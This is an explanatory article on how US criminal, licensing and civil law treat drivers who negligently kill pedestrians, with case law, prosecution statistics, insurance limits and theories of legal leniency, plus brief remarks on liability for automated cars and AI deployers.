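# Legal leniency toward human negligence, and whether companies that deploy AI will inherit it

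## What does the law ask of someone who kills by accident?

Negligence is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. People kill others through negligence every day, most visibly on the roads, and the law generally treats these deaths far more mildly than deliberate killings. In the United States, a driver who kills a pedestrian through inattention often pays a small fine, faces no criminal charge, and leaves the civil claim to an insurance company. Companies now run cars, chatbots and medical software that do work people used to do, and these systems also make mistakes that hurt people. Courts and legislatures have not settled whether to treat these companies as mildly as careless drivers.

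Several branches of law respond to a death on the road, and they require different degrees of carelessness to impose consequences. In a hypothetical case, a driver in Brooklyn, sober and within the speed limit, glances at a text on the phone in her hand while turning left. Her car hits and kills a man crossing with the walk signal.

### How much care is enough

The law compares defendants to an imaginary reasonable person, and a defendant's own abilities do not change that standard. A nervous beginner and a tired nurse driving home from a night shift owe the same care as any other driver.

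The best-known attempt to say how much care that is comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had checked and readjusted the mooring lines. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed it, and it sank. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have saved it, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the loss if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for skipping a precaution when

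B < P × L

(The published opinion prints the inequality sign backwards, but the words beside it make the meaning clear.) Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard the barge during working hours, because the harbour was crowded and crews were constantly moving barges.

The formula can be applied to the phone with some invented numbers. Suppose that waiting until the car is parked takes the driver a minute, worth $1, that a glance at the screen in city traffic adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, and that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. P × L is then $10, ten times the cost of waiting, so the glance is negligent. Driving home at ten miles an hour, by contrast, might take an extra hour, worth $20, and remove a one-in-ten-million risk of killing somebody, worth $1. A reasonable person would not take that precaution. If a driver kills someone while taking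 every precaution that was worth taking, the victim's family loses a negligence suit.

In practice nobody has these figures, and according to the commentary printed with the case, estimates of each of the three variables can differ from person to person. The judge asks jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, without having them multiply anything. The formula is a way of understanding that question.

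### One crash, four systems

The Brooklyn driver first faces a traffic ticket. New York bans drivers from using a handheld device in a moving car, and *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1225-D* sets the fine for a first violation at $50 to $200, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Anyone who holds a phone conspicuously is presumed to be using it unless she can show otherwise. *Drivers to exercise due care* (New York State Senate, 2014) covers drivers who seriously injure a pedestrian through lack of due care. It allows a fine of up to $750, up to 15 days in jail, a driving course and suspension of the licence. Courts also apply it to deaths. The New York Appellate Digest describes a bus driver who ran over an 88-year-old man in a marked crosswalk while turning right in 2014. The man died within four weeks. An administrative judge found the violation proved by "clear and convincing evidence",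 a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the driver lost his licence for six months.

Many traffic rules apply whether or not the driver was careless, so a driver who runs a red light without noticing it has still broken the law. This is the criminal and regulatory form of strict liability, in which a person can be guilty without a guilty state of mind. Lawmakers tolerate it partly because the consequences for the offender are small. In New York, for example, a traffic infraction is not legally a crime.

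A criminal charge is another matter. The prosecutor chooses whether to bring one and has to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Most American discussion of what must be proved starts from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. Antill (2022), writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, calls its ranking of mental states dominant in American criminal law. Two of those mental states matter for accidents:

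- **Recklessness** means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The driver knows the danger and goes ahead.
- **Criminal negligence** means failing to notice such a risk when one should have, where the failure is a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take.

In both cases the departure from proper conduct must be gross, which separates criminal negligence from ordinary negligence. The Code's homicide sections, reprinted in the open casebook H2O, make manslaughter (which includes reckless killing) a second-degree felony and negligent homicide a third-degree felony.

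New York's courts require more than a fatal lapse of attention to convict a driver of criminally negligent homicide. On a foggy, wet night in 1985, a truck driver on an interstate highway hit a police car that had stopped in his lane with its emergency lights flashing, and killed two people. He said he had not seen the lights. A jury convicted him, but the state's highest court threw the conviction out. Judge Hancock (1990), in *People v. Boutin*, accepted that failing to see the car might well be civil negligence, but held that the crime required the driver to have done something blameworthy that created the risk, such as speeding dangerously, racing or ignoring a signal. An appeals court applied the rule again in December 2023. A box truck doing about 60 in a 55 zone had hit the car of an off-duty state trooper who was slowing to turn, and pushed it into oncoming traffic. The experts for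 both sides blamed the truck driver's inattention. Justice Powers (2023), in *People v Munise*, still held the evidence insufficient and threw out a prison sentence of one to three years.

The driver with the phone failed to look because she was using it illegally, whereas the two truck drivers' failures to look had no explanation. A prosecutor could therefore argue that picking up the phone was the blameworthy act missing from the other two cases. Her lawyer would answer that a one-second glance at a lawful speed is much less serious than the 90-mile-an-hour driving in the cases where courts upheld convictions. The outcome would probably depend largely on how long she looked.

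A 2014 New York City law makes ordinary negligence enough for a misdemeanor when a driver who fails to exercise due care injures a pedestrian with the right of way. Judge Garcia (2021), in *People v Torres*, upheld the law in the case of a truck driver who had killed a woman in a crosswalk. So the Brooklyn driver could get a criminal record for a lapse that would not be a crime in much of the country. A concurring judge described criminal statutes that rest on ordinary negligence as "exceedingly rare".

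Licensing agencies decide whether the person should keep driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can act on negligence that is less than gross, including misjudgment and inattention. Its hearing officers consider the driver's record and attitude, the chance of a repeat, the deterrent effect of a sanction and how much the person drives. They can revoke, suspend or restrict the licence, impose probation or do nothing. In New Jersey the process begins with a letter, and the driver has 25 days to contest a proposed suspension, or 10 in urgent cases, according to the New Jersey Motor Vehicle Commission's *Fatal Accident Hearing Process*. New York holds its licence hearing separately from the ticket hearing. Streetsblog's *The New York State DMV Primer* (2014) defends the separation, arguing that merging the hearings would make licences harder to suspend because the ticket hearing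 requires a higher standard of proof.

The criminal and administrative penalties for the same death can differ widely. Nunzio Favara killed a 90-year-old pedestrian in Brooklyn in January 2017 while turning left. The criminal case ended with a $250 fine and two courses. He kept his licence until a hearing in December 2018, when an administrative judge revoked it. He expected it back after 30 days, but the Department of Motor Vehicles refused to return it, and Justice Baily-Schiffman (2020), in *Matter of Favara v New York State Dept. of Motor Vehs*, declined to interfere.

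The fourth system is the civil suit, in which the dead man's family sues for money. According to a legal digest from the National Academies, the family must show that the driver owed a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused the death, that this general kind of harm was foreseeable, and that there are damages to compensate. Each point need only be more likely true than not. The phone ban helps the family because breaking a safety statute without excuse normally counts as negligence in itself (negligence per se) if the statute aims to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim.

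An 1847 New York law limits families who win their case to compensation for financial loss, roughly what the dead person would have earned. According to Newsday, 48 states also let families recover for emotional loss, and in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have let New York families do the same. An insurer normally pays, up to the limit of the policy.

Comparative fault divides responsibility for an injury among several parties by percentage, and a victim who was partly to blame usually recovers less. Courts can also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter. Ordinary carelessness is not enough for these; the plaintiff usually has to show malice or something close to recklessness.

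An SUV driver hit and killed Rasha Shamoon, a teacher, while she was cycling in New York. The police accepted the driver's account and blamed her. The motor vehicle department relied on the police report and refused to hold a hearing, although the driver, aged 21, already had five convictions for moving violations. A civil jury later found unanimously against him. Streetsblog's *DMV Primer* (2014), which describes the case, comes from a lawyer whose colleague tried it, so it is not a neutral source.

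### When the defendant is a company

If the Brooklyn driver had been delivering parcels for an employer, the family would sue the employer too. Vicarious liability is an employer's duty to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, however carefully the employer hired and trained them. In the barge case, the shipping company was liable for the mistake of its employee who had checked the mooring lines. Courts have yet to settle whether the doctrine covers software, which is not an employee.

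The family might also claim that the car was defective. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defects in their products, which fall into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a single unit. The National Academies digest gives the example of a soda bottle made with thinner glass than the maker specified, and a 2014 paper from Brookings, the Washington research institute, gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that leaves the factory with prototype braking software by accident. A design defect is a flaw that every unit shares, and courts identify one either by what consumers expect or by weighing the risk against a safer alternative. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to disclose a foreseeable danger.

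Manufacturing defects fall under strict liability, which in civil law means a duty to pay for harm caused, without proof of carelessness. Taking every possible care is no defence. Lawyers often describe all of product liability this way, but design and warning claims are closer to negligence. As the Brookings paper points out, the newer statement of the law ties these claims to foreseeable risks, and asking whether a company should have foreseen and reduced a risk is very nearly asking whether it was careful.

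When a car has some automation, legal responsibility for a crash depends on what the human was supposed to be doing. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the system may steer and brake, but a person must supervise throughout. A driver who looks at her phone while using it is still negligent, though the manufacturer may share the blame. With automated driving, as in Waymo's driverless taxis, the system performs the whole task and nobody needs to watch, so there is no driver to ticket, prosecute or strip of a licence.

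A similar distinction separates the developer, which builds an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it on or among the public. Waymo is both, but a hospital that buys diagnostic software from a vendor is only a deployer. When the software misses a tumour, the hospital and the vendor may well blame each other.

### Two meanings of leniency

People who complain that the law is lenient toward careless drivers may mean that it demands too little care, or that it does too little to those who fall short. These complaints call for different remedies. *Boutin* is an example of the first. The court decided that failing to see a police car was not grossly careless, so the driver had committed no homicide offence to punish.

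*Bonilla v. NYS Department of Motor Vehicles* (2023) is an example of the second, which is leniency in the strict sense, a response that is small relative to the harm done and the fault found. A man turning left onto Broadway killed a pedestrian who was in the crosswalk with the signal in her favour, and he admitted that he had not seen her. The department did not lower the standard for him. It found on clear and convincing evidence that he had failed to exercise due care, revoked his licence and allowed him to apply for a new one after 30 days. He challenged even that penalty in court and lost.

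The Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, which for the glance at the phone was $10. A driver who considered only her own finances would instead compare it with her expected liability, the chance of causing harm multiplied by what the law would make her pay. If a death would cost her $100,000, her expected liability for the glance is ten cents, less than the dollar it costs to put the phone away. Fear for her own safety and her conscience may still stop her from glancing at the phone, but her expected liability will not. A stricter standard of care would not change this, because the glance already violates the existing one.

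## How lightly are drivers who kill treated in practice?

Neither the US Justice Department nor the federal Department of Transportation tracks how often prosecutors charge drivers who kill pedestrians or cyclists. New York State's agencies do not either, as Newsday learned when it investigated deaths on Long Island. The evidence comes from reporters and campaign groups who matched deaths to police reports and court files, usually for one city at a time.

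### Charges and fines

The most recent count, *What Is A Life Worth In NYC?* (January 2026), comes from Streetsblog, a news site that sympathises with street-safety campaigners. It followed up all ten New York City pedestrian deaths from January 2025 for which the police had identified the driver. Seven drivers were charged, none with homicide and most often with failing to yield. Three of those seven cases had ended when the article came out. One driver paid $250 and did community service, and another paid $200 and took five days of driving classes. The third, a 76-year-old woman who had killed a woman over 70, paid $50, did community service and took a driving course.

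Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate. If prosecutors brought a homicide charge against one such driver in ten, ten cases would include no homicide charge about a third of the time. If they charged one in four, that would happen about 6% of the time. So homicide charges may be occasional in New York, but they are unlikely to be common.

For two of the three uncharged drivers, part of the reason was that the police said the victim had crossed against the light or walked into the road. A victim's mistake is not a defence to a crime, but Kazis (2016), in *Tort Concepts in Traffic Crimes*, argued from a handful of cases that New York's police treat it as one. In 2011 a truck driver turned without signalling and killed a cyclist. The police noted that the cyclist should not have been passing on the right, found "error" on both sides and closed the case.

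New York case law makes it hard for even a determined prosecutor to convict a driver who kills. *People v. Boutin* required some blameworthy act beyond the failure to see. In 2008, in the case of a speeding teenager whose crash killed three passengers, the same court held that speeding amounts to criminal negligence only in combination with something else, such as running a red light. Streetsblog calls this the "rule of two". In 2009 the court threw out the homicide conviction of a man who had entered a Brooklyn parkway by its exit ramp and killed a motorcyclist while making a U-turn across three lanes to get out. That left reckless driving, which carries a $300 fine for a first offence. Bills that would make a single traffic violation enough for a new crime, "death by vehicle", had not reached a full vote in the state Senate by January 2026.

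The most detailed study from elsewhere is the Star Tribune's *In crashes that kill pedestrians, the majority of drivers don't face charges* (2016), which traced all 95 pedestrian deaths in the Minneapolis–St Paul area from 2010 to 2014. Courts convicted 28 drivers, mostly of misdemeanors such as speeding or careless driving, and locked up 14. The nine who got more than three months had driven drunk, fled or, in one case, driven with a dangerous medical condition. A man who killed a wheelchair user who was crossing with the light got probation and a $300 fine. One county attorney brought no charge over a woman's death in a crosswalk because the driver had not been drunk, speeding or using a phone.

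Newsday did a similar count for Long Island, as did the public radio newsroom LAist for Los Angeles and the local news site The Signal for Halifax, Canada. Streetsblog (2013) described a study of the San Francisco Bay Area by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom. The Philadelphia figure comes from an advocacy group, the Bicycle Coalition of Greater Philadelphia, and appeared in WHYY's *Philadelphia drivers rarely prosecuted for crashes that kill pedestrians, cyclists*.

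| Place and period | What the count covers | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, January 2025 | 10 pedestrian deaths with a known driver | 7 drivers charged, none with homicide | Streetsblog |
| Minneapolis–St Paul area, 2010–2014 | 95 pedestrian deaths | 28 drivers convicted | Star Tribune |
| Long Island, 2019–2020 | 135 pedestrian and cyclist deaths | 20 drivers prosecuted | Newsday |
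| San Francisco Bay Area, five years | 238 drivers at fault or suspected of a crime | 60% faced no criminal charge | Streetsblog |
| Philadelphia, 2017–2018 | 95 deaths | 16% of drivers charged with a felony | WHYY (advocacy count) |
| Los Angeles, 2010–2019 | 2,109 traffic deaths of all kinds | 158 arrests for vehicular manslaughter | LAist |
| Halifax, 2018–2025 | 20 pedestrian deaths | 85% of drivers faced no criminal charge | The Signal |

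These percentages are not directly comparable. The Los Angeles ratio makes prosecutors look the most lenient, but it counts every traffic death, including drivers who killed only themselves, and leaves out drivers who were charged without being arrested. Many drivers in the other counts did nothing wrong. On Long Island, excluding deaths that Newsday attributed to victims' errors or road conditions raises the share of drivers prosecuted from about 15% to about 30%. The Bay Area study, which looked only at drivers at fault or under suspicion, found that 40% faced charges. As a rough estimate, a driver who kills someone through some fault of their own has about a one-in-three chance of a criminal charge, usually a misdemeanor.

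Even a driver who kills several people may receive only a traffic ticket. In February 2025 a pickup driver in Florida failed to slow down and hit the back of a van carrying a Massachusetts family on holiday at Disney World, killing a mother, two of her children and their grandmother. The Florida Highway Patrol found him at fault and ticketed him for careless driving, the strongest charge Florida law allowed, according to the Boston television station WHDH.

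### New York's Right of Way Law

New York City tried to make the law harsher in 2014. Until then, carelessly injuring a pedestrian there was normally a traffic infraction, even after the state raised the penalties in 2010 in response to the deaths of two small children on a Chinatown sidewalk. A footnote in Gopee's opinion in *People v Urena* (2016) gives official figures for 2008 to 2011, when 670 pedestrians and cyclists died and 361 drivers were charged with failing to exercise due care. Even if every charge had followed a death, nearly half the deaths would have led to no such charge.

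In 2014, the Right of Way Law, section 19-190 of the city's Administrative Code, made such carelessness a misdemeanor when the victim has the right of way. It protects cyclists as well as pedestrians, and the maximum penalty is a $250 fine and 30 days in jail. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant was driving, hit the victim, failed to yield and caused an injury, and that the victim was in the road lawfully. A driver who hits someone darting out against the signal does not break this law.

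The law's drafters wanted drivers to have to prove due care, and the law was read that way in Gopee. But under the city's settlement with the bus drivers' union, the prosecutor must prove a lack of care. Kazis points out that such a settlement does not bind the courts.

Drivers challenged the law, arguing that ordinary negligence is too little fault for a crime and that state traffic law bars the city from setting a harsher rule. Gopee rejected both arguments in 2016, in the case of a woman whose van had killed a pedestrian in a Queens crosswalk. The state's highest court also rejected them in *People v Torres*, where Judge Garcia reasoned that the constitution allows some crimes that require no fault, and that a city may punish the same conduct more severely than the state. Judge Wilson agreed with the result but pointed to two sections of state traffic law that may bar cities from turning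 infractions into crimes. Neither driver had raised those sections, so a future defendant still could.

Prosecutors rarely use the law. According to Kazis, the police had made 22 arrests under it by March 2015. A count by the advocacy group Transportation Alternatives found that prosecutors had used the law in 3% of the cases it covered (Streetsblog, 2015). Court statistics for 2023 show it as the top charge in 33 cases, which led to 14 fines and two jail sentences. The driver in *Torres* paid a $750 fine and $88 in fees for that offence and a traffic infraction together (Streetsblog, 2019). A conviction leaves a criminal record, but the maximum fine is lower than the $750 that state law already allowed for the infraction.

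### Drunk drivers, drivers who flee, and England

Drunk drivers get much harsher treatment. Transportation Alternatives found that over about a year New York's prosecutors pursued at least 10,000 drunk-driving cases and fewer than 40 for failing to yield. Failing to yield contributed to 5,966 fatal and injury crashes, and impairment to 897. These counts overstate the contrast, because driving drunk is a crime even when nobody gets hurt, and police catch many drunk drivers who haven't crashed.

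California is making its law harsher still. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed four bills on drunk driving, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs 4 new California DUI laws. Advocates want more next session* (2026). They will make it easier for prosecutors to bring felony charges against repeat offenders, and murder charges after a death. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs "Braun's Law" and Package of Bills* (2026) describes one of the bills, which covers drivers who plead guilty to a lesser charge after an arrest for drunk driving. Courts must now warn these drivers that impaired driving is extremely dangerous to human life and that a repeat could bring a murder charge. The warning helps prosecutors in a later case prove that the driver knew the risk, and so was reckless rather than negligent.

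Drivers who flee can be punished only if they are caught. Streetsblog's *Hit-and-Run Drivers Injure Thousands* (2019) counted 5,699 hit-and-run crashes with injuries in New York City in one year, and 492 arrests. Some of the drivers police traced said they had not known they had hit anyone, and were not charged.

England and Wales punish ordinary carelessness more heavily. Causing death by careless driving has been a crime there since 2008, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Drivers are careless if they drive worse than a competent and careful driver would, which is close to the test in New York's Right of Way Law. The sentencing guideline in force since July 2023 ranges from a community order to four years in custody, and a conviction normally brings a driving ban of at least a year. Campaigners still think the courts are too lenient. Cycling UK's *Shocking numbers of drivers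 involved in cyclists' deaths avoid jail* makes that case using replies from ten police forces, so its count comes from an advocacy group and covers only part of the country.

### Keeping the licence

A state that does not jail a careless driver can still take away their licence. The largest study of whether states do this is by CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom. Its reporters asked every district attorney in California for a list of vehicular manslaughter cases from 2019 to early 2024, and all but one provided it. They then obtained state driving records for more than 2,600 of the defendants.

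CalMatters (2025) found that about 1,000 of the drivers it examined, nearly 40%, held a valid licence in early 2025. Nearly 200 drivers had records showing a conviction for misdemeanor manslaughter but no suspension. One of them, a truck driver who killed a medical trainee by making a U-turn in front of a motorcycle, got probation, and his commercial licence was still valid. About 400 drivers, or 15%, got a ticket or had another collision after the fatal one, though the records do not show who caused the later collisions.

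The 40% figure is an imperfect measure of leniency because it includes people who had not been convicted and people who had regained their licences after a suspension. It also leaves out drivers who were never charged, who presumably did better. The 200 convictions without a suspension are stronger evidence of leniency, because a court had established fault in those cases.

California law explains much of the result. Drivers convicted of felony manslaughter must lose their licence for three years, but most misdemeanor convictions do not require this, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can choose to do nothing. Drivers also lose their licence automatically if they reach four points in a year, six in two years or eight in three. Manslaughter adds two points, a speeding ticket one, and using a phone at the wheel none. CalMatters found hundreds of convictions missing from the department's files.

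Some drivers avoid even the two points. A 2020 law lets a California judge pause almost any misdemeanor case, set conditions and then dismiss it, over the prosecutor's objection. CalMatters (2025) identified about three dozen drivers who avoided a manslaughter conviction this way, and none had the case on their driving record. One had fallen asleep and run over a cyclist, and he got a ticket for running a red light a few months after the judge paused his case. The true number is probably higher, because courts often seal these files. The state Senate voted 33 to 0 for a bill that would add the two points anyway, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 953* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB953* (2026) lists the bill in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee at the end of June 2026.

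### What the family receives

A civil claim is meant to compensate for the loss, but the payment is usually capped at the limit of the driver's insurance. Since January 2025, California has required drivers to carry at least $30,000 in coverage for the injury or death of one person, double the previous minimum. Pennsylvania requires $15,000, and New York requires $50,000 for a death.

For comparison, the US Department of Transportation's 2024 value for each death a safety measure would prevent is $13.7 million. Economists call this the value of a statistical life and derive it from what people give up to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. California's minimum insurance cover is about 0.2% of that amount.

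Wrongful-death awards are usually much lower than $13.7 million, because they compensate the survivors and not the person who died. No single figure is typical, since awards vary widely with the victim's age and income. For example, if a 40-year-old woman was giving her family $40,000 a year and would have worked for another 25 years, her family has lost about $1 million, before any reduction for getting the money early. New York law compensates only financial loss, so the family of a retired victim may be able to claim very little.

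If the driver who killed her has $30,000 of liability insurance, her family can in principle win the full $1 million and collect the rest from the driver personally, but this seldom works. The insurer will typically offer the $30,000 early, on condition that the family drops all further claims. If the family refuses, it must pay for a trial against someone who may own almost nothing. State law protects part of a debtor's wages and often some of a home's value. Bankruptcy can cancel a debt for ordinary negligence, though not one for killing someone while driving drunk. A lawyer who works for a share of the proceeds will therefore usually advise the family to take the insurance money.

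Families do better when someone other than the driver can pay. They may have their own insurance against underinsured drivers. The driver's insurer may have to pay the whole judgment if it unreasonably refuses to settle within the policy limit. Federal rules require most interstate trucking companies to carry at least $750,000 in liability coverage, and an employer or manufacturer may be able to pay far more than the driver. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal Florida crash with driver assistance switched on, the family settled with the driver before trial and took its case against Tesla to a jury.

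For the Brooklyn driver with New York's minimum insurance, a glance at the phone that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone creates an expected payment of five cents. Her insurer would pay that, and she would notice it only through her premiums.

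## Why is the law lenient toward careless drivers?

Lawyers, historians and psychologists have offered several explanations for this leniency, but most cover only part of it. Prosecutors rarely bring homicide charges, licensing agencies often do nothing, and victims' families usually collect no more than the insurance limit. A good explanation should also account for why American courts punish drunk drivers harshly and English courts can jail a driver for ordinary carelessness, even though the law is usually lenient.

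### A lapse shows little wickedness

A criminal conviction condemns a person as well as punishing them. The legal scholar Henry Hart argued in 1958 that only acts deserving the community's condemnation should be crimes. A driver who fails to see a pedestrian usually meant no harm and knew of no particular danger. On this view, the law is lenient because it judges drivers by their fault, which is small even when the harm is severe.

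The role of luck strengthens the argument for leniency. If a glance at a phone carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, then for each driver who kills, roughly a million others do the same without killing anyone. The driver who kills did nothing worse than the rest. Kazis's *Tort Concepts in Traffic Crimes* suggests this is one reason criminal condemnation seems out of place after a crash. But the same reasoning would support heavier punishment for every driver who glances at a phone, and no state has shown much interest in doing that.

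The explanation fits drunk drivers well, because they chose to drink and then chose to drive, but it fits New York's treatment of sober drivers less well. In *People v. Boutin*, New York's highest court required a blameworthy act beyond the failure to see. In 2008 it held that the act must be "morally blameworthy", meaning bad enough to condemn seriously even if no one had died. Some prosecutors concluded that they now had to prove the driver knew of the danger, which would turn negligence into recklessness. Courts in New Hampshire and Texas followed *Boutin*, but Oregon's Supreme Court refused to, because the statute requires only that the driver grossly failed to notice a serious risk. These states define criminal negligence in much the same words, so how blameworthy a driver must be to be convicted depends partly on the judges.

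Kazis thinks the law is lenient because of an unspoken agreement, shared even by the campaigners who wanted tougher punishment, that a crash is a loss to be allocated, rather than because of how culpable drivers are. One sign is that police count a victim's mistakes in the driver's favour, as an insurance adjuster would. Another is that supporters of the city's bus drivers wanted them exempt from the Right of Way Law because they were "doing their duty". That argument resembles the immunity that shields officials from civil suits but is no defence to a crime. Kazis's evidence comes from a single state, and he offers his reasons for the agreement as hypotheses.

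### Jurors and judges drive too

One of those hypotheses is that legislators, police officers and judges sympathize with careless drivers. Most drivers remember close calls, and these officials would hate to think of themselves as people who nearly committed a crime.

British law is lenient toward careless drivers partly because jurors have hesitated to treat them as killers. In 1937 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a driver who killed someone was guilty of manslaughter only if the negligence was of a very high degree. Juries were reluctant to convict even in bad cases, and in 1956 Parliament created a separate offence of causing death by reckless or dangerous driving, with a maximum sentence of five years rather than life. The hope was that jurors who would not convict a driver of manslaughter might convict on a charge with a milder name. In 2008 a new offence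 of causing death by careless driving lowered the required fault again.

American legislatures also created a lesser offence, vehicular manslaughter, because prosecutors found it hard to win homicide verdicts even against negligent or reckless drivers, according to *Should Law Subsidize Driving?* (Shill, 2020). Shill's main source for juries' reluctance to convict is a short entry in a legal encyclopedia. Jurors do not give reasons for their verdicts, so the claim that they acquit because they are drivers too rests mostly on what lawyers and politicians have said about them.

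Civil cases offer more direct evidence that jurors forgive careless drivers. In *The American Negligence Rule*, Grady (2019) found that American juries routinely excused drivers who had not checked a blind spot. Judges used to order a new trial after such a verdict, which usually led the defendant to settle for less than the full loss. Now they increasingly let the verdict stand. In a 2016 California case, the defendant failed to yield and drove into the side of the plaintiff's car, and the plaintiff owed the defendant's court costs.

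Grady's examples also include surgeons who left sponges inside patients and pharmacists who dispensed the wrong drug. Few jurors have done either job, so the sympathy seems to extend to anyone who slips during a routine task. Jurors are not always lenient, however. A jury convicted the truck driver in *Boutin*, and judges overturned the conviction. In most fatal crashes no jury hears a criminal case, because the police or the prosecutor decided against a charge. If sympathy for the driver matters, it matters mainly in the decisions of police and prosecutors.

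### People who share a risk

Another argument is that drivers owe each other little because they all endanger each other. The law professor George Fletcher gave the best-known version in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that whether it is fair to make one person pay for another's injury depends on how the risks they impose on each other compare. Two planes in the same airspace create similar risks for each other, so a pilot owes compensation for a mid-air collision only if he was careless. If a plane falls on a house, the plane's owner must pay even if nobody was careless, because houses do not endanger planes.

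Fletcher called risks of the first kind reciprocal, and argued that a victim has a right to compensation only for harm from a nonreciprocal risk, one "greater in degree and different in order" than any the victim imposed in return. This principle explained some puzzling old cases. In 1910 a Minnesota court made a shipowner pay $500 for damage to a dock during a storm, although the captain had been right to stay tied up rather than put to sea. On Fletcher's account, the shipowner owed compensation because the ship had endangered the dock far more than the dock endangered the ship.

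Fletcher wrote, "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving." His theory excuses careful drivers, but a careless driver goes beyond the shared level of risk and has to pay. The theory therefore gives no reason for leniency toward careless drivers.

The argument that drivers impose similar risks on each other fits pedestrians badly, as Fletcher saw, because someone crossing a street on foot puts the driver in almost no danger. He listed motoring, along with oil spills and sonic booms, among the activities that impose nonreciprocal risks on the people around them. By his reasoning, an injured pedestrian should not have to prove that the driver was careless. American courts do require that proof, and he attributed this to a rival idea, expressed in the Hand formula, that victims must absorb the harm from any risk that benefits society on balance. Dutch law is closer to Fletcher's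 view. According to Shill, a driver in the Netherlands who hits a pedestrian or cyclist under 14 bears the whole loss, and one who hits somebody older bears at least half, with narrow exceptions for crashes beyond the driver's control.

A defender of the American rule could reply that the risks even out over a lifetime for most adults, who both walk and drive, but they do not for children, people too old or too disabled to drive, or people who cannot afford a car. Fletcher conceded that grouping risks is a matter of judgment, and he gave no firm answer for a car and a bicycle. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, goes further and finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity. Slavny argues that it matters more how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. That would still often favour the pedestrian,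 since the driver usually gets most of the benefit of the trip.

Fletcher also thought that an excessive risk entitles the victim to compensation but does not by itself justify criminal penalties for the person who created it. Someone could use this view to defend the mild criminal treatment of careless drivers, but only if the victims' families were actually compensated.

### Insurance money and blood money

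Families are often not paid in full, and a norm among injury lawyers may help explain why, alongside the usual explanation that most drivers have too little money. For *Blood Money, New Money, and the Moral Economy of Tort Law*, Baker (2001) interviewed 39 injury lawyers in Connecticut in 1999, of whom 18 worked only for plaintiffs and 15 only for defendants. Nearly all described a norm against taking a careless defendant's own savings or house, and some called such money "blood money". One defence lawyer described the norm as an unwritten union rule: "you take the coverage and you go home."

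The lawyers' reasons were partly practical. Trials are slow, and bankruptcy can let a defendant keep most of what he owns. One lawyer imagined a defendant with a $100,000 policy and $60,000 of equity in a house. Collecting the equity would take a trial and about five years, and in that time the client could earn the same $60,000 by investing the insurance money. That would require a return of almost 10% a year, and Baker points out that the lawyer left out the interest Connecticut adds when a defendant rejects a formal offer and is then ordered to pay more than that offer.

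Baker observed that a whole credit industry makes its living by collecting from people with little money, so he did not accept that defendants had nothing to take. The norm itself caused some of the delay, because defence lawyers assumed that a plaintiff who asked for personal money was bluffing, so they resisted. The lawyers also objected on moral grounds that doctors and drivers make mistakes, that insurance exists to pay for them, and that ruining a second family would not help. Most of the lawyers said their clients felt the same way. None of the lawyers had heard of a defendant losing a home to an injury judgment.

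Exceptions to the norm depended on how blameworthy the defendant was. Lawyers felt free to pursue the personal assets of a defendant who had broken the law by driving uninsured, or a wealthy one who had bought little insurance. After one crash left a boy in a coma, his parents' lawyer found that the driver, who had a $100,000 policy, owned twelve properties. The lawyer attached many of them, and the driver paid a significant sum. Three plaintiffs' lawyers rejected the norm and said their duty was to the client. One of them said, "I take the houses," and compared this with insurers who stall until elderly claimants die.

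Baker's lawyers were not a random sample. He found them by referral, looked for dissenters once the story began to seem one-sided, and treats the interviews as evidence of what lawyers believe they do. Even so, the interviews suggest that drivers' inability to pay is only part of the explanation. Many drivers could pay something, but the people who might collect the money think they shouldn't.

Drivers' lack of money also does not explain why other penalties are mild. If a driver cannot pay, there is more reason to rely on penalties that do not depend on wealth, such as losing a licence. State legislatures influence the size of a typical insurance policy, because they set the minimum coverage a driver must carry.

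### Policy and habit

Those low minimums are part of a pattern that Shill traces through traffic law, zoning, tax and insurance. In each field he finds rules that lower the cost of driving by shifting it to other people, and he calls these rules subsidies, intended or not. In his example from injury law, courts impose strict liability only on activities that are both extremely dangerous and uncommon. He argues that driving is dangerous enough to qualify and is exempt only because it is so common. The economist Steven Shavell, whom he cites, would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

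The negligence rule is a subsidy to drivers when compared with a rule that every driver pays for every injury. But negligence also governs most accidents other people cause, so compared with them, drivers get no special favour. Strict liability would also help families less than it appears to, because more of them would have a valid claim but each would still face the same insurance limit.

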